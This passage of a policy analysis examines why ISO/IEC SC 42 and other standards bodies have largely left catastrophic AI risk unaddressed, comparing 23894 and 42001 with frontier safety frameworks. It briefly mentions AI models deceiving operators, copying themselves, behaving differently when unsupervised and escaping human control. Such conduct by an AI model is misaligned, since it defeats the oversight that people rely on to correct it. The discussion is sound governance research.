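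A lab could adopt this rule without asking a standards body. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published frontier safety frameworks with a similar structure, so the leading companies developed the practices first, as Cihon's parallel route allowed. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al.), also published in May 2023, surveyed experts on what labs trying to build AGI should do. Its results could help a committee decide which practices have enough support to standardise. Formal projects on frontier AI risk did not begin until 2026.

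The delay fits the argument that standards bodies should keep to well-established problems. But they may not have needed to wait so long, since the 2019 process checklist required far less technical knowledge than a test for dangerous capabilities.

### Government safety institutes

By August 2024, the UK, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had set up AI safety institutes, which are state-backed organisations that study the safety of advanced AI. Some also test frontier models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that these institutes could bring expertise and official credibility to standards work and coordinate through their international network.

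The paper compared three groups of countries that might write standards together. The smallest was the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 agreement on AI between ten countries and the European Union. Another option centred on the United States and China, and a third used the broad membership of SC 42. The paper rated each for its ability to keep up with AI, its legitimacy and its technical expertise:

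| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, possibly with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| SC 42's membership | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The paper thus left safety thresholds, the most direct way to limit dangerous systems, to a small group of like-minded governments. It described ISO and IEC as slow, noting that they typically revise a standard only every five years. It also suggested that SC 42's members work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, even though NIST had listed it as needing more research before standardisation.

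The low rating for expertise is hard to reconcile with Cihon's claim that international standards bodies give experts unusual influence. The ratings are judgements and come without a count of who sat on SC 42, so they can't refute his claim. The rating and the claim could both be right if the rules favour experts but few frontier AI specialists attend, which would support the explanation based on committee membership.

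Cihon's warning about priorities had largely held up five years later, when *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* still used his description of AI standards as mainly serving market efficiency and ethics. Standards bodies had concentrated on general terminology and had only recently moved towards risk management. AI safety institutes had done little standards work by then, although the US institute's official tasks included helping to develop trusted standards.

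## The ISO/IEC standards on AI risk and management

SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, created it by resolution at a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the resolution also made Wael William Diab of the United States chair, a post he still holds. JTC 1 wanted a "system integration entity", a committee whose general documents would help other committees write standards for AI in hospitals, banks or factories. SC 42 also took over a big data programme that JTC 1 had started in 2015.

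In December 2020, ISO listed six published SC 42 standards. By February 2024, there were 25, according to Diab (2024), in *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach*. The current list from ISO has 43 published documents and 49 under development, counting amendments. Totals vary a little with the date and the method of counting, and iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a page in a standards seller's catalogue, gives 45 published. The 43 on ISO's list fall roughly into these groups:

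| Subject | Published | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and big data | 13 | Data quality, in six parts |
| Robustness, quality, control and testing | 8 | TR 24028 on trustworthiness, TS 8200 on controllability |
| Risk, management and governance | 5 | 23894, 42001, 42005 |
| Bias, transparency and explainability | 4 | TR 24027 on bias |
| Computing methods and knowledge engineering | 4 | Overview of machine-learning hardware |
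| Ethics, benefits and the environment | 3 | TR 24368 on ethical and societal concerns |
| Life cycle and applications | 3 | Collection of AI use cases |
| Terms and basic framework | 2 | 22989 on concepts and terminology |
| Functional safety | 1 | TR 5469 |

Data is the largest group in SC 42's catalogue, with almost a third of the documents, and many of the others deal with ordinary software engineering. Ethics doesn't dominate the list, and none of the titles mentions weapons, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Cihon's 2019 view that SC 42 mainly served market efficiency still fits the catalogue fairly well.

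### What the main documents cover

ISO/IEC 22989 defines the terms used in the other standards. Its scale of automation includes fully automated systems, which can carry out their whole mission without outside help, and systems that can change their own goals or field of use without anyone's control or oversight. The latter are close to what people worried about loss of control have in mind.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) calls such a system "the domain of science fiction" in a footnote about this scale. Adam Leon Smith edited SC 42's report on bias, so at least one experienced participant put his name to that view. The footnote probably shows little more than that, especially since James Gealy, SaferAI's standardisation lead, is also an author. Still, SC 42 had defined an uncontrolled system by 2022 and has published no standard about preventing one.

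The ISO/IEC document that comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk is TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems. Its scope covers observing a system's state, transferring control and dealing with uncertainty during the transfer. This would help the designer of a driverless car that has to return control to a driver. But the scope does not mention corrigibility, which IEEE's superintelligence committee had recommended.

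Several of the best-known documents are technical reports, which cannot contain requirements. TR 24027 describes ways to measure and address bias at every stage from data collection to use. TR 24028 surveys threats to trustworthy AI and ways to reduce them, but its scope excludes setting levels of trustworthiness. TR 24368 gives an overview of ethical and societal concerns without advocating any particular set of values. These restrictions probably made the reports easier to agree on, but they also mean that none of the three limits what an AI system may do.

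SC 42 has dealt with AI that could kill people through its work on functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that has to work correctly to prevent an accident, such as an emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant. TR 5469 covers AI inside such equipment, conventional equipment that keeps an AI-controlled machine safe, and the use of AI to design safety equipment. A failure in a chemical plant could cause mass casualties, so the committee's work went beyond fairness and privacy. But functional safety starts from a known machine with a known hazard, whereas a general-purpose model that explains how to culture a pathogen may be working as its designers intended.

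ISO/IEC 42005 comes closer to the public's point of view because it gives guidance on assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable applications could affect individuals and societies. An assessor could include mass casualties as an effect on society, though the document's published scope doesn't single out any particular harm.

Some of the unfinished projects may matter more for catastrophic risk. ISO's list includes standards on human oversight, on the data an AI incident report should contain, and on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A red-teaming standard could be a good place to specify tests for dangerous capabilities, if its drafters decide to include any.

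### How 23894 works

ISO/IEC 23894, *Guidance on risk management*, published in February 2023, is SC 42's general guidance on AI risk. It builds on ISO 31000, a risk management guideline for organisations of every kind, and has to be read alongside it. For the first three principles, ISO/IEC 23894 gives no specific guidance beyond ISO 31000.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are those of the organisation. Standards for medical devices instead define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO/IEC acknowledge in a note that the two meanings often cause confusion.

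The difference matters for catastrophic risk because a medical-device maker has to start from the patient who might be hurt, while a company following ISO 31000 starts from its own objectives. The company can make public safety one of them, and ISO/IEC 23894 includes safety in an annex of common objectives. Under its main text, organisations should also take account of the impact on the environment and stakeholders. So the definition can cover harm to strangers, but the company has a lot of room to decide how much that harm counts. The European Union is having a separate risk standard written for its AI law, partly because it wanted one centred on harm to people.

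An organisation that follows 23894 would go through roughly these steps:

1. Senior managers commit to managing risk, assign responsibilities and provide staff and money.
2. The organisation describes the AI system, what it is for and where people will use it. It also sets its risk criteria, the yardstick for deciding which risks it will accept.
3. It identifies what could go wrong, why, and who would suffer.
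4. It analyses how likely each outcome is, how bad it would be and how well existing safeguards work.
5. It compares the results with its criteria.
6. If a risk is too high, it removes the source, makes the outcome less likely or limits the damage. Then it checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and does more if not.
7. It monitors the system, keeps records and repeats the process as things change.

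The organisation should talk to people inside and outside it throughout the process. ISO/IEC suggest that these people can help identify problems with data, define fairness and decide where a system needs human oversight. These examples fit a bank's credit model much better than a model with knowledge of virology, partly because the committee had largely finished the text before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

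The organisation itself sets the acceptable level of risk in the second step. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO/IEC 23894 lists what to consider when setting criteria, such as how to measure consequences and likelihood, how to keep measurements consistent and how to treat several risks together. The standard gives no figure for the acceptable level. Top management is accountable for the result, and a separate oversight body, such as a board, checks how management handles risk.

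A committee writing for every kind of organisation could hardly have set a single limit on acceptable risk, since a tolerable error rate for a film-recommendation system would be far too high for a medical one. It could have set a limit for only a few extreme outcomes, but ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, so that limit would have been a recommendation.

### What 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, turns much of this into requirements. The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its leaders then adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assess its AI risks against them and choose how to treat the ones that are too high. A designated manager approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk.

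ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, and to take the results into account in its risk assessment. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore not meet the standard.

An annex lists 38 reference controls on topics such as data, system testing, suppliers, information for users and a way for staff to report concerns. The organisation compares its chosen safeguards with this list and writes a *statement of applicability*, which explains why it has included or left out each control. Once the system is running, the organisation audits itself, reports to senior management and corrects any problems it finds.

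A frontier developer could manage all its catastrophic-risk work under these standards. It could define a model's ability to help with bioterrorism as a risk, test for it and require a named executive to approve the remaining risk. But another developer could build its management system around biased outputs and leaked customer data. An auditor might ask why it had ignored biological weapons, particularly if its impact assessment seemed superficial, but could not cite a clause that requires the developer to test for that risk.

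### What a certificate shows

Diab gave a commercial reason for 42001. Customers may not trust an AI supplier, and a certificate from an independent auditor assures them that the supplier has considered fairness, inclusiveness, accountability and similar matters. SC 42 also wrote ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that do these audits, so that certificates from different bodies are roughly equivalent.

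The certificate is evidence that an organisation has a working management system for the activities the certificate covers. This means that somebody is responsible for AI risk, and that the organisation applies written criteria and keeps records that an outsider can inspect. Getting certified could be a real improvement for a company that had none of this.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is poor evidence that a model is safe. The auditor doesn't measure what the model can do, and the standard sets no threshold that the model must meet. Two certified developers may define acceptable risk very differently. A certificate's scope can also be narrow, so a buyer needs to check whether it covers the training of new models or only a particular product.

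Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a 42001 certificate. Microsoft and Google also have certificates for some of their AI services. All three also have frontier safety frameworks, which do name biological weapons. A reader would learn far more about how Anthropic handles that danger from its framework than from its certificate.

### The Oxford comparison

In an October 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, the medical-device standard ISO 14971 and a guide to safety in standards. The comparison covered six parts of risk management: the overall system, the criteria, and the identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment of risks.

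This close reading of published documents can show that a company has not explained something, but the company may still do it internally, as the memo often points out. The five frameworks were also among the oldest and most established, so they may be better than average.

The frameworks were much more specific about danger. They named the risks to assess, usually including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks. They also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer has to add safeguards. Microsoft first looked for early signs of a dangerous capability and ran deeper tests only if it found them. General risk standards rarely include this kind of trigger. Meta tied its thresholds to three decisions: stop development, do not release, or release. The frameworks also mentioned safeguards that are scarce in ISO/IEC 23894, such as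 filtering out misuse and releasing a model in stages.

The frameworks often did not explain why these measures made the risk acceptable. Most did not define risk or justify their thresholds. They relied heavily on tests of the model without showing how a test score translated into a probability of harm. It was also unclear whether a "high" level for cyberattacks meant as much danger as a "high" level for biology. The standards offered a vocabulary for these questions and a more thorough process. An organisation following them would look for new kinds of risk instead of only checking a fixed list, record the limits of its knowledge and assess what danger remained after it had treated the risks.

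Aviation, a mature industry, limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,155 years of continuous flying. Most thresholds in the AI frameworks described scenarios to avoid and gave no number. But aviation has decades of accident data and a regulator to enforce its limit, so it may not be fair to expect the same from AI yet.

Ziosi and colleagues recommended that future standards for frontier AI combine the strengths of both. Developers should:

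- justify their thresholds and connect them to the likelihood and severity of harm
- decide in advance what each result will lead to, including stopping development
- use several methods of analysis, since model tests alone are not enough
- say when outside experts will take part, and how
- give staff protected channels for reporting problems, and publish results with clear rules on what they may redact
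- assess the risk left after safeguards and explain whether they weighed it against the benefits

The memo left out ISO/IEC 42001 because it is about management systems. The memo noted that several frameworks had channels for reporting incidents or rule-breaking, and that ISO 31000 and 23894 did not explicitly address incident reporting. But 42001 has controls on reporting concerns and on telling users about incidents, so this gap is smaller if a company uses the whole family of standards. Like the other two, 42001 has no capability thresholds, which is the more important gap.

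### An illustrative example: help with a biological weapon

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot. Its testers find that people with no laboratory training make noticeably better plans for producing a dangerous pathogen when they use the chatbot than when they use a search engine. The companies and figures in this example are invented.

The developer, Company A, follows ISO/IEC 23894. The company estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the model will help somebody carry out an attack that would otherwise have failed, and it expects such an attack to kill 10,000 people. Multiplying these gives one expected death per year. Company A's criteria allow up to five, which it justifies by the model's value for medical research. It therefore accepts the risk, releases the model and monitors how people use it.

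Company B has the same model and the same estimates, but different criteria. It will accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an event that kills over 1,000 people. The estimated chance is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times that limit. Company B adds filters that it expects to stop 90% of the attacks, which lowers the estimate to 1 in 100,000. This is still ten times its limit, so it has to find better safeguards or withhold the model.

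Both companies have followed 23894's process. Somebody might reasonably object to Company A's criteria, but 23894 contains no limit that Company A has broken.

Suppose Company A also has a frontier safety framework with a capability threshold. If a model gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon, the company must have strong misuse filters and tight security for the model's weights before release. The test result crosses the threshold, so the company must delay the release until those safeguards are ready. Its belief that an attack is very unlikely no longer matters, because the rule depends on what the model can do.

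The threshold isn't always the stricter rule. A slightly weaker model could score just below the threshold but have hundreds of millions of users, so that the estimated chance of an attack is again 1 in 10,000. If the original model went only to a dozen vetted vaccine researchers, the estimated chance might fall to 1 in 10 million.

| Situation | 23894, Company A's criteria | 23894, Company B's criteria | Capability threshold |
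|---|---|---|---|
| Model helps novices, public release | Release and monitor | Add safeguards or hold back | Hold back until named safeguards are ready |
| Score just below threshold, huge audience | Release and monitor | Add safeguards or hold back | Release |
| Model helps novices, a dozen vetted users | Release and monitor | Release and monitor | Hold back until named safeguards are ready |
| Staff never think of biological misuse | Release, risk not assessed | Release, risk not assessed | Test anyway, because the framework names it |

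The last row may be the most important in practice. The guidance in 23894 calls for a comprehensive approach, so a thorough team following it ought to think of biological misuse. A less thorough team could miss it, but a framework that lists the danger would remind them. If the framework omits a danger, a team is more likely to find it through the open-ended search that 23894 calls for.

The probabilities are the weakest part of the 23894 calculation because nobody has a good record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to estimate them. If the true chance were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, Company A would be unknowingly accepting a hundred expected deaths per year, far above its own limit. Testers can measure a model's help to novices more directly, which is a good reason to use a capability threshold as a backstop. But whoever sets the threshold must decide how much help is too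 much, and that decision relies on an implicit guess about likelihood, which Ziosi and colleagues want developers to state openly.

In both approaches the company chooses its own limit. A developer can set a lax threshold or revise it later, just as Company A set lax criteria. But a threshold adds a commitment about a named danger, and if the company publishes it in advance, outsiders can notice when the threshold changes.

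### Do the standards exclude catastrophic risk?

The texts of SC 42's standards don't rule out catastrophic risk, though the catalogue might suggest otherwise. ISO/IEC 23894 is for anyone who develops or uses AI. It covers any risk specifically related to AI and mentions new or emergent risks. A developer could use the standard as written to analyse the chance of its model escaping human control.

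The standards don't require anyone to assess catastrophic risks. A company can follow ISO/IEC 23894 or obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without testing whether its AI system can help with weapons, can copy itself or tends to deceive its operators. This is sensible for a company that recommends films, but it leaves a frontier developer to judge the most serious risks for itself.

The committee's leaders had heard of the subject. One of Diab's slides from February 2024 lists five common ethical and societal issues, credited to the consulting firm Accenture: privacy, bias, job displacement, unintended consequences and "the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI outgrows human intelligence and control. The other slides describe projects on bias, transparency, safety equipment and many other topics, but none on the singularity. The slides end with the opportunity for standards to "fuel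 AI market growth and accelerate adoption".

That fits the explanation based on institutional incentives. A standard on bias can reassure a bank considering an AI system, whereas few banks ask their suppliers about runaway superintelligence. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Diab was presenting the committee to outsiders and would naturally have emphasised the benefits. The slides also don't show whether anyone had unsuccessfully proposed a project on catastrophic risk.

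National bodies took a similar tone with the public. Standards New Zealand's *A constructive approach to AI*, apparently written in 2023, contrasts people's dread of AI with the calmer, more constructive approach of ISO and IEC, and says the two organisations won't be making headlines with pictures of the Terminator. Its examples of their work are risk management, bias, trustworthiness, societal and ethical concerns, and software quality. *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, an article by the American national body ANSI, likewise explains AI risk management with the examples of bias, privacy problems and security breaches.

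The New Zealand article is good evidence of how a national body wanted the public to see this work, but much weaker evidence of what SC 42's experts believed. Catastrophic risk appears in it only as a film image, and calm is a selling point, much as it was for IEEE in 2016. Whoever wrote it may never have attended a meeting, and a standards body has an obvious reason to sound reassuring even if some of its members are worried. The article also contains no argument that extreme risks are unreal or that another institution should deal with them.

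### A proposal that names the danger

In April 2024, China's national body asked SC 42 to write guidance on the risks of generative AI, with an Alibaba employee as project leader. The proposal, ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), warns that easy access to knowledge might help malicious people cause harm without specialised training, and gives CBRN knowledge and malware as examples. It also argues that 23894 lacks objectives and risk sources for generative AI, and that 42001 lacks controls for generative AI's particular risks.

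An outline from June 2024 goes further, listing among its eight objectives that generated knowledge should pose "no catastrophic threat" to people, society or the environment. It labels this a new objective for generative AI, and describes others, such as fairness and privacy, as existing objectives that needed refinement or had become more important. This supports the criticism that the older standards had no explicit place for catastrophic risk.

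The outline also covers loss of control. Under human autonomy, it tells developers to avoid "uncontrollable model autonomy", and gives the example of a model that learns to behave differently when unsupervised. This guidance is much closer to the concerns of IEEE's superintelligence committee than anything in the scope of TS 8200.

However, the objective uses the word "catastrophic" broadly, since it also includes obscene content, phishing and emotional attachment to chatbots. It also states that generated knowledge "shall fully consider" its influence on society, including easier access to CBRN information. This is worded as a requirement but has no test or limit, and it's hard to know how an auditor would check it.

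China's national body made a partly commercial case for the proposal, as the rules on market relevance encourage. It argued that large companies would gain public trust and market acceptance, and that smaller ones could sell new services for evaluating and auditing AI. Market incentives therefore did not have to keep catastrophic risk out of the standards. Once generative AI was a major product, the national body could present the risk of biological weapons and customer confidence as parts of the same project.

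The committee accepted the project, which ISO now lists as TS 25568, at the committee-draft stage, and SC 42 has separately begun preliminary work on model safety. This is some evidence against the idea that catastrophic risk could never get past SC 42's voting rules, though the countries may have voted mainly to get guidance on hallucinations and copyright. The proposal schedules publication for January 2027. If by then the catastrophic-threat objective has been dropped or turned into a general call for responsible use, the consensus-procedure explanation will have the kind of evidence from SC 42 that it has so far lacked.

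## Who takes part: fifty interviews with AI standards experts

SC 42's published standards show what its members could agree on but reveal very little about who argued for what. Many standards bodies don't disclose who proposed a standard or whose staff drafted it. Roberts and Ziosi got around this by interviewing 50 people who write AI standards, use them or develop alternatives to them. Their May 2025 paper is mainly about whether standards can make language models fairer, but it also covers at length who attends the meetings and why some of the most important AI companies don't.

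### How the study worked

Roberts and Ziosi used maximum variation sampling, which meant seeking people in very different positions. Some wrote standards in the traditional bodies, others worked for rival institutions such as business consortia, and others decided whether a government or company would use the standards. People who write standards know the procedures best, but they also have an interest in their own institution writing more standards. One interviewee said that to some of them "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

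In these semi-structured interviews, everyone got the same broad questions, and the interviewer could follow up on the answers. The questions covered the current standards, whether they suit advanced AI, and whether traditional bodies or other institutions should fill the gaps. Because the group was so varied, it took more interviews than usual before new ones stopped adding much.

Roberts and Ziosi report themes without saying how many interviewees raised each one, so "multiple interviewees" could mean three people or thirty. ISO funded the research through a 2023 grant, but several of the findings are unflattering to ISO.

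The study used fairness as its test case because the subject was complex but fairly mature, and language models had recently made it harder. With an older system that ranks job applicants, a researcher can compare how it ranks men and women. A language model writes text for thousands of purposes, and any bias it picked up in training passes into every product built on it. This makes fairness a good test of how standards bodies cope when a subject they had begun to understand changes. It is a less obvious guide to catastrophic risk, which they had barely worked on.

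### Many countries, unequal influence

SC 42 had 45 participating and 25 observing countries when Roberts and Ziosi wrote, up from 31 and 16 in December 2020. By September 2025 it had 49 participating countries, 26 observing countries and more than 800 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). About 250 people attend a plenary meeting, half of them online. A third of the member countries are developing nations, and one interviewee called AI standardization the most diverse standards process they had been involved in.

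Membership doesn't guarantee influence. Interviewees said that countries in the Global North sent far larger delegations and spoke more, while those in the Global South often abstained. The business plan's list of officers fits this pattern, with people from the United States, Europe, Japan and Australia holding 17 of the 19 posts. The United States and Ireland have four each, while China and South Africa have one each.

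Interviewees also thought that civil society groups and small companies had too little say, mainly because taking part takes so much time. One estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that some experts, paid generously by large technology companies, spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. Even reading the standards costs money. *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper on AI governance, reports that buying the fourteen AI standards ISO had produced by summer 2022 cost about $2,500.

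*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) bases its case for private standards on open processes with many kinds of participant. SC 42 is formally open, but someone with five hours a week to spend on it can't participate much.

Large technology companies have another advantage because each country has one vote and these companies operate in many countries. Some interviewees said that companies place experts on several mirror committees at once. A company with employees on twelve of these committees could in principle block a draft that most countries support, because twelve votes against are enough if only the 45 participating countries vote. But its employees would have to persuade the other members of all twelve committees, and Roberts and Ziosi don't identify a ballot that a company swung this way.

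Other research suggests the same, though little of it is based on counts of participants. Roberts and Ziosi cite Auld, Casovan and colleagues (2022) for the finding that North American and European participants dominate standard-setting and that companies outweigh civil society and academia. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes a similar tilt towards the technology industry in Europe's AI committees. Auld and colleagues focus mostly on strategy, distinguishing companies and campaigners who try to fend off government rules from those who engage with governments and those who try to lead by example. They found that work on AI ethics standards mostly involved engaging with governments, which may give the first standards a lasting advantage. If so, the early choice of bias and transparency could have shaped the agenda even after the technology changed.

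None of this shows that large companies kept catastrophic risk out. Google and Microsoft, which already had people on the American mirror committee in 2019, later wrote their own frontier safety frameworks. The groups that interviewees wanted more of would probably have raised other subjects too. A consumer association, for example, is more likely to ask about misleading chatbots than about self-replicating models.

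Some of those groups do have a formal place in SC 42 as liaison organisations. ISO's June 2026 list has 28, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, Small Business Standards and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. None of the 28 is an AI safety institute or has extreme risk from AI as its main concern, though a government institute could work through its national body instead.

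This supports the explanation based on committee membership fairly well. Near-term harms had organised advocates on the committee, while catastrophic risk did not. No interviewee in Roberts and Ziosi's paper complains that safety researchers were missing, but the interviews were about fairness, so they had little reason to.

### Why OpenAI had little reason to attend

The interviewees said that several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent from standards work. They thought this was partly because these companies have no tradition of taking part. An older firm in telecommunications or computing, by contrast, may have had a standards department for decades.

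The bigger reason is that frontier developers can sell their products without a standard. A company that makes internet equipment wants to help choose the protocols its products must follow. OpenAI can sell ChatGPT without agreeing on anything with Anthropic, so it loses little commercially by skipping standards meetings unless a law or a customer makes a standard matter.

Attendance also takes years to produce results. Suppose a developer had hired someone new to standards in January 2023. By the interviewees' estimate, this person would have been comfortable with the procedures around mid-2024. If they had then got a 36-month project approved, the standard would be due in mid-2027.

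Meanwhile, developers could work with faster institutions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by several frontier developers, publishes technical reports on how to assess dangerous capabilities. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, builds benchmarks for performance and safety. AI safety institutes issue guidance and tests. Interviewees said that these documents often serve as standards, and that their writers work more closely with developers.

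On this account, incentives partly determined who joined the committees, so membership and incentives are hard to separate as explanations. OpenAI's absence can't by itself explain why committees treated bias differently from catastrophic risk, because OpenAI was also missing from the work on bias. Its absence probably mattered more for catastrophic risk, because far fewer people outside the frontier labs had tested whether a model could help with weapons. Plenty of people in universities, banks and consulting firms knew how to test a credit model for bias, so SC 42 could write about bias without the labs.

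IEEE's membership looks similar, except that it includes Chinese technology companies. IEEE's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC)*, a roster from June 2026, lists 82 people. Fourteen represent only themselves, and many others come from universities. Nobody is listed as coming from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta, although three people have no affiliation listed. Alibaba has three members, Huawei and Lenovo have two each, and the Shanghai AI Lab has one. Alibaba trains large models itself, and one of its employees was named to lead SC 42's project on generative AI risks. The finding that frontier developers stay away therefore describes American companies better than Chinese ones.

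### Three years for a standard

Interviewees said an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. These figures match ISO's planned schedules, which start only after members have approved the proposal. The whole process often takes longer. Times in the table are counted from the meeting where SC 42 agreed to hold the first ballot or, for 42001, approved the project plan. The starting dates come from ISO/IEC JTC 1's history of SC 42.

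| Document | Start | Published | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 6254, explainability | October 2020 | September 2025 | 59 |
| 42001, management systems | October 2020 | December 2023 | 38 |
| TS 12791, treatment of bias | October 2021 | October 2024 | 36 |
| 42005, impact assessment | April 2022 | May 2025 | 37 |
| 42006, requirements for auditors | October 2022 | July 2025 | 33 |

The ballot accounts for three or four months in most rows, so several of these projects roughly kept to the longest official schedule. The document on explainability (ways to make a model's decisions understandable) took almost five years.

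TS 12791 is an example of how AI can change while a standard is being developed. In October 2021, SC 42 agreed to ballot a project on unwanted bias in classification (sorting cases into groups) and regression (predicting numbers). ChatGPT appeared 13 months later. When the document came out in October 2024, the most widely discussed AI systems produced text, and Roberts and Ziosi question how far the document applies to them.

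Part of the delay comes from having to agree on the technical answer first. Researchers had several established ways to reduce bias in classification: rebalancing the training data, changing the learning algorithm or correcting the model's outputs afterwards. There was much less agreement on what a fair output from a language model would be, so the experts had less to write down.

Efforts to include more people slowed standards work further. Newcomers often couldn't attend every meeting. Some reopened questions that were nearly settled, and others didn't fully understand the procedures. This is awkward for anyone who wants both faster standards and wider participation, including people who want more safety researchers to join.

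ISO and IEC have quicker routes, including one that lets approved outside organisations submit a finished specification. Roberts and Ziosi think these are still slow compared with AI development, and that lighter scrutiny could make it easier for a company to get its preferences adopted. At a meeting in July 2025, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, called the typical standards development cycle "not fit for purpose for what AI needs", according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025).

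Slow procedures could delay a standard on catastrophic risk, but they don't explain why SC 42 didn't start one. The committee approved its first project on bias in October 2018 and published the resulting report in 2021. A project on dangerous capabilities that began at the same meeting could have taken twice as long and still appeared in 2024.

### How bias got in

Many of the interviewees doubted that standards bodies could handle a subject as morally contested as fairness. Delegates are supposed to put their objections in technical terms. One interviewee explained that standards traditionally specify a measurement and what a device should look like, whereas fairness depends heavily on the circumstances. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, reached a similar view after analysing more than 500 AI standards. He thinks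 attempts to turn fairness or well-being into technical requirements can gloss over political disputes.

ISO's technical management board originally excluded "societal concerns" from SC 42's programme. At its first meeting, in April 2018, SC 42 asked the board to lift the exclusion. The committee accepted that the term was very broad and partly outside the scope of its parent committee, so it sent a paper explaining what it had in mind. The board agreed, and six months later SC 42 approved the bias report.

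A formal rule against work on a value-laden subject was quickly lifted once the committee wanted to take it up. IEC had never imposed the exclusion. The committee's published history shows no similar request about catastrophic risk, nor any rule that would have made one necessary.

The next problem was to write something that countries with different laws could accept. According to Roberts and Ziosi, the resulting report, TR 24027, treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. An invented example shows what this leaves out. A bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups. In the first group 60 people would repay, and in the second 40 would. A perfectly accurate model approves exactly those people. An engineer who looks only at accuracy will find no bias, even though the model approves more people from the first group.

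A US rule of thumb gives a different answer. Under this rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most favoured group's rate may indicate discrimination. Here the second group's rate is only two-thirds of the first's, so the perfect model gets flagged. Whether the model is unfair depends on why fewer people in the second group would repay and what a bank should do about it, and engineers have no special authority on either question.

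One interviewee said that deploying a system under a standard that followed the four-fifths rule would be illegal in the UK. A committee writing an international standard could instead describe how to measure differences in accuracy, without forcing any country to change its idea of fairness.

Committees that can't agree on a result or a limit can still agree on a procedure or a measurement. Schiff puts TR 24027 among the documents that raise expectations about performance but usually don't set a numerical threshold.

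Both methods would have worked for parts of catastrophic risk. A committee could have standardised how to measure a model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities without saying how much skill is too much. It could also have required developers to look for dangerous capabilities and record the results. These standards would have left out the hardest question, as the bias report did.

In one respect catastrophic risk should be easier to agree on, since no national body wants an engineered pandemic. The dispute is more about how likely such events are and how much developers should spend to prevent them. *Regulatory Markets* says it is probably wise to let engineers write standards that stop an autonomous vehicle from randomly losing control, but argues against leaving disputes about values to private technical bodies. By that reasoning, some work on preventing AI accidents would suit engineers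 better than work on fairness does.

Bias still had real cases behind it, an advantage that clever wording couldn't supply. While SC 42 was meeting in October 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped a hiring tool because it was biased against women. A year later, researchers published evidence of racial bias in an algorithm that managed patients' health care. A delegate who wanted to work on bias could point to harm that had already happened and to discrimination laws that companies already had to follow.

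### The trailing edge and the leading edge

Based on these findings, Roberts and Ziosi argue that traditional standards bodies should keep to trailing-edge problems and leave leading-edge ones to faster institutions. They note that ISO has moved in this direction since the 1990s, as it struggled to respond to new technologies.

Roberts and Ziosi's argument depends on a difference between AI and ordinary products. A standard for a shipping container can give its dimensions and the loads it must bear, and a manufacturer needs little else. Nobody can write an equally complete standard for testing a language model, because the best tests keep changing and some of the model's properties become clear only after people start using it. They therefore want a standard for the general process and a separate, more detailed technical specification for carrying it out.

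An ISO standard might require a developer to evaluate its model before release. MLCommons could supply the benchmark and replace it when it no longer tests newer models well, without repeating the standard's three-year process. AI safety institutes could do the same with their own tests. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI already have liaisons with SC 42, but Roberts and Ziosi found that relations with the safety institutes appeared weak.

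They rejected two other options. The first was for ISO to use its quicker procedures and its technical specifications more often, but they thought this would weaken its ability to build consensus and still be slower than the alternatives. The second was for governments and companies to bypass the traditional bodies altogether, which has a precedent in internet standards. ISO tried to develop its own, but engineers preferred those of newer organisations such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, and ISO's had little success.

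### Would companies limit harm without pressure?

The internet precedent is weaker than it looks, because companies needed common internet standards for their products to work together and have no such need for safety standards. If a consortium of AI developers writes its own safety tests, its members may be tempted to choose tests their models can already pass.

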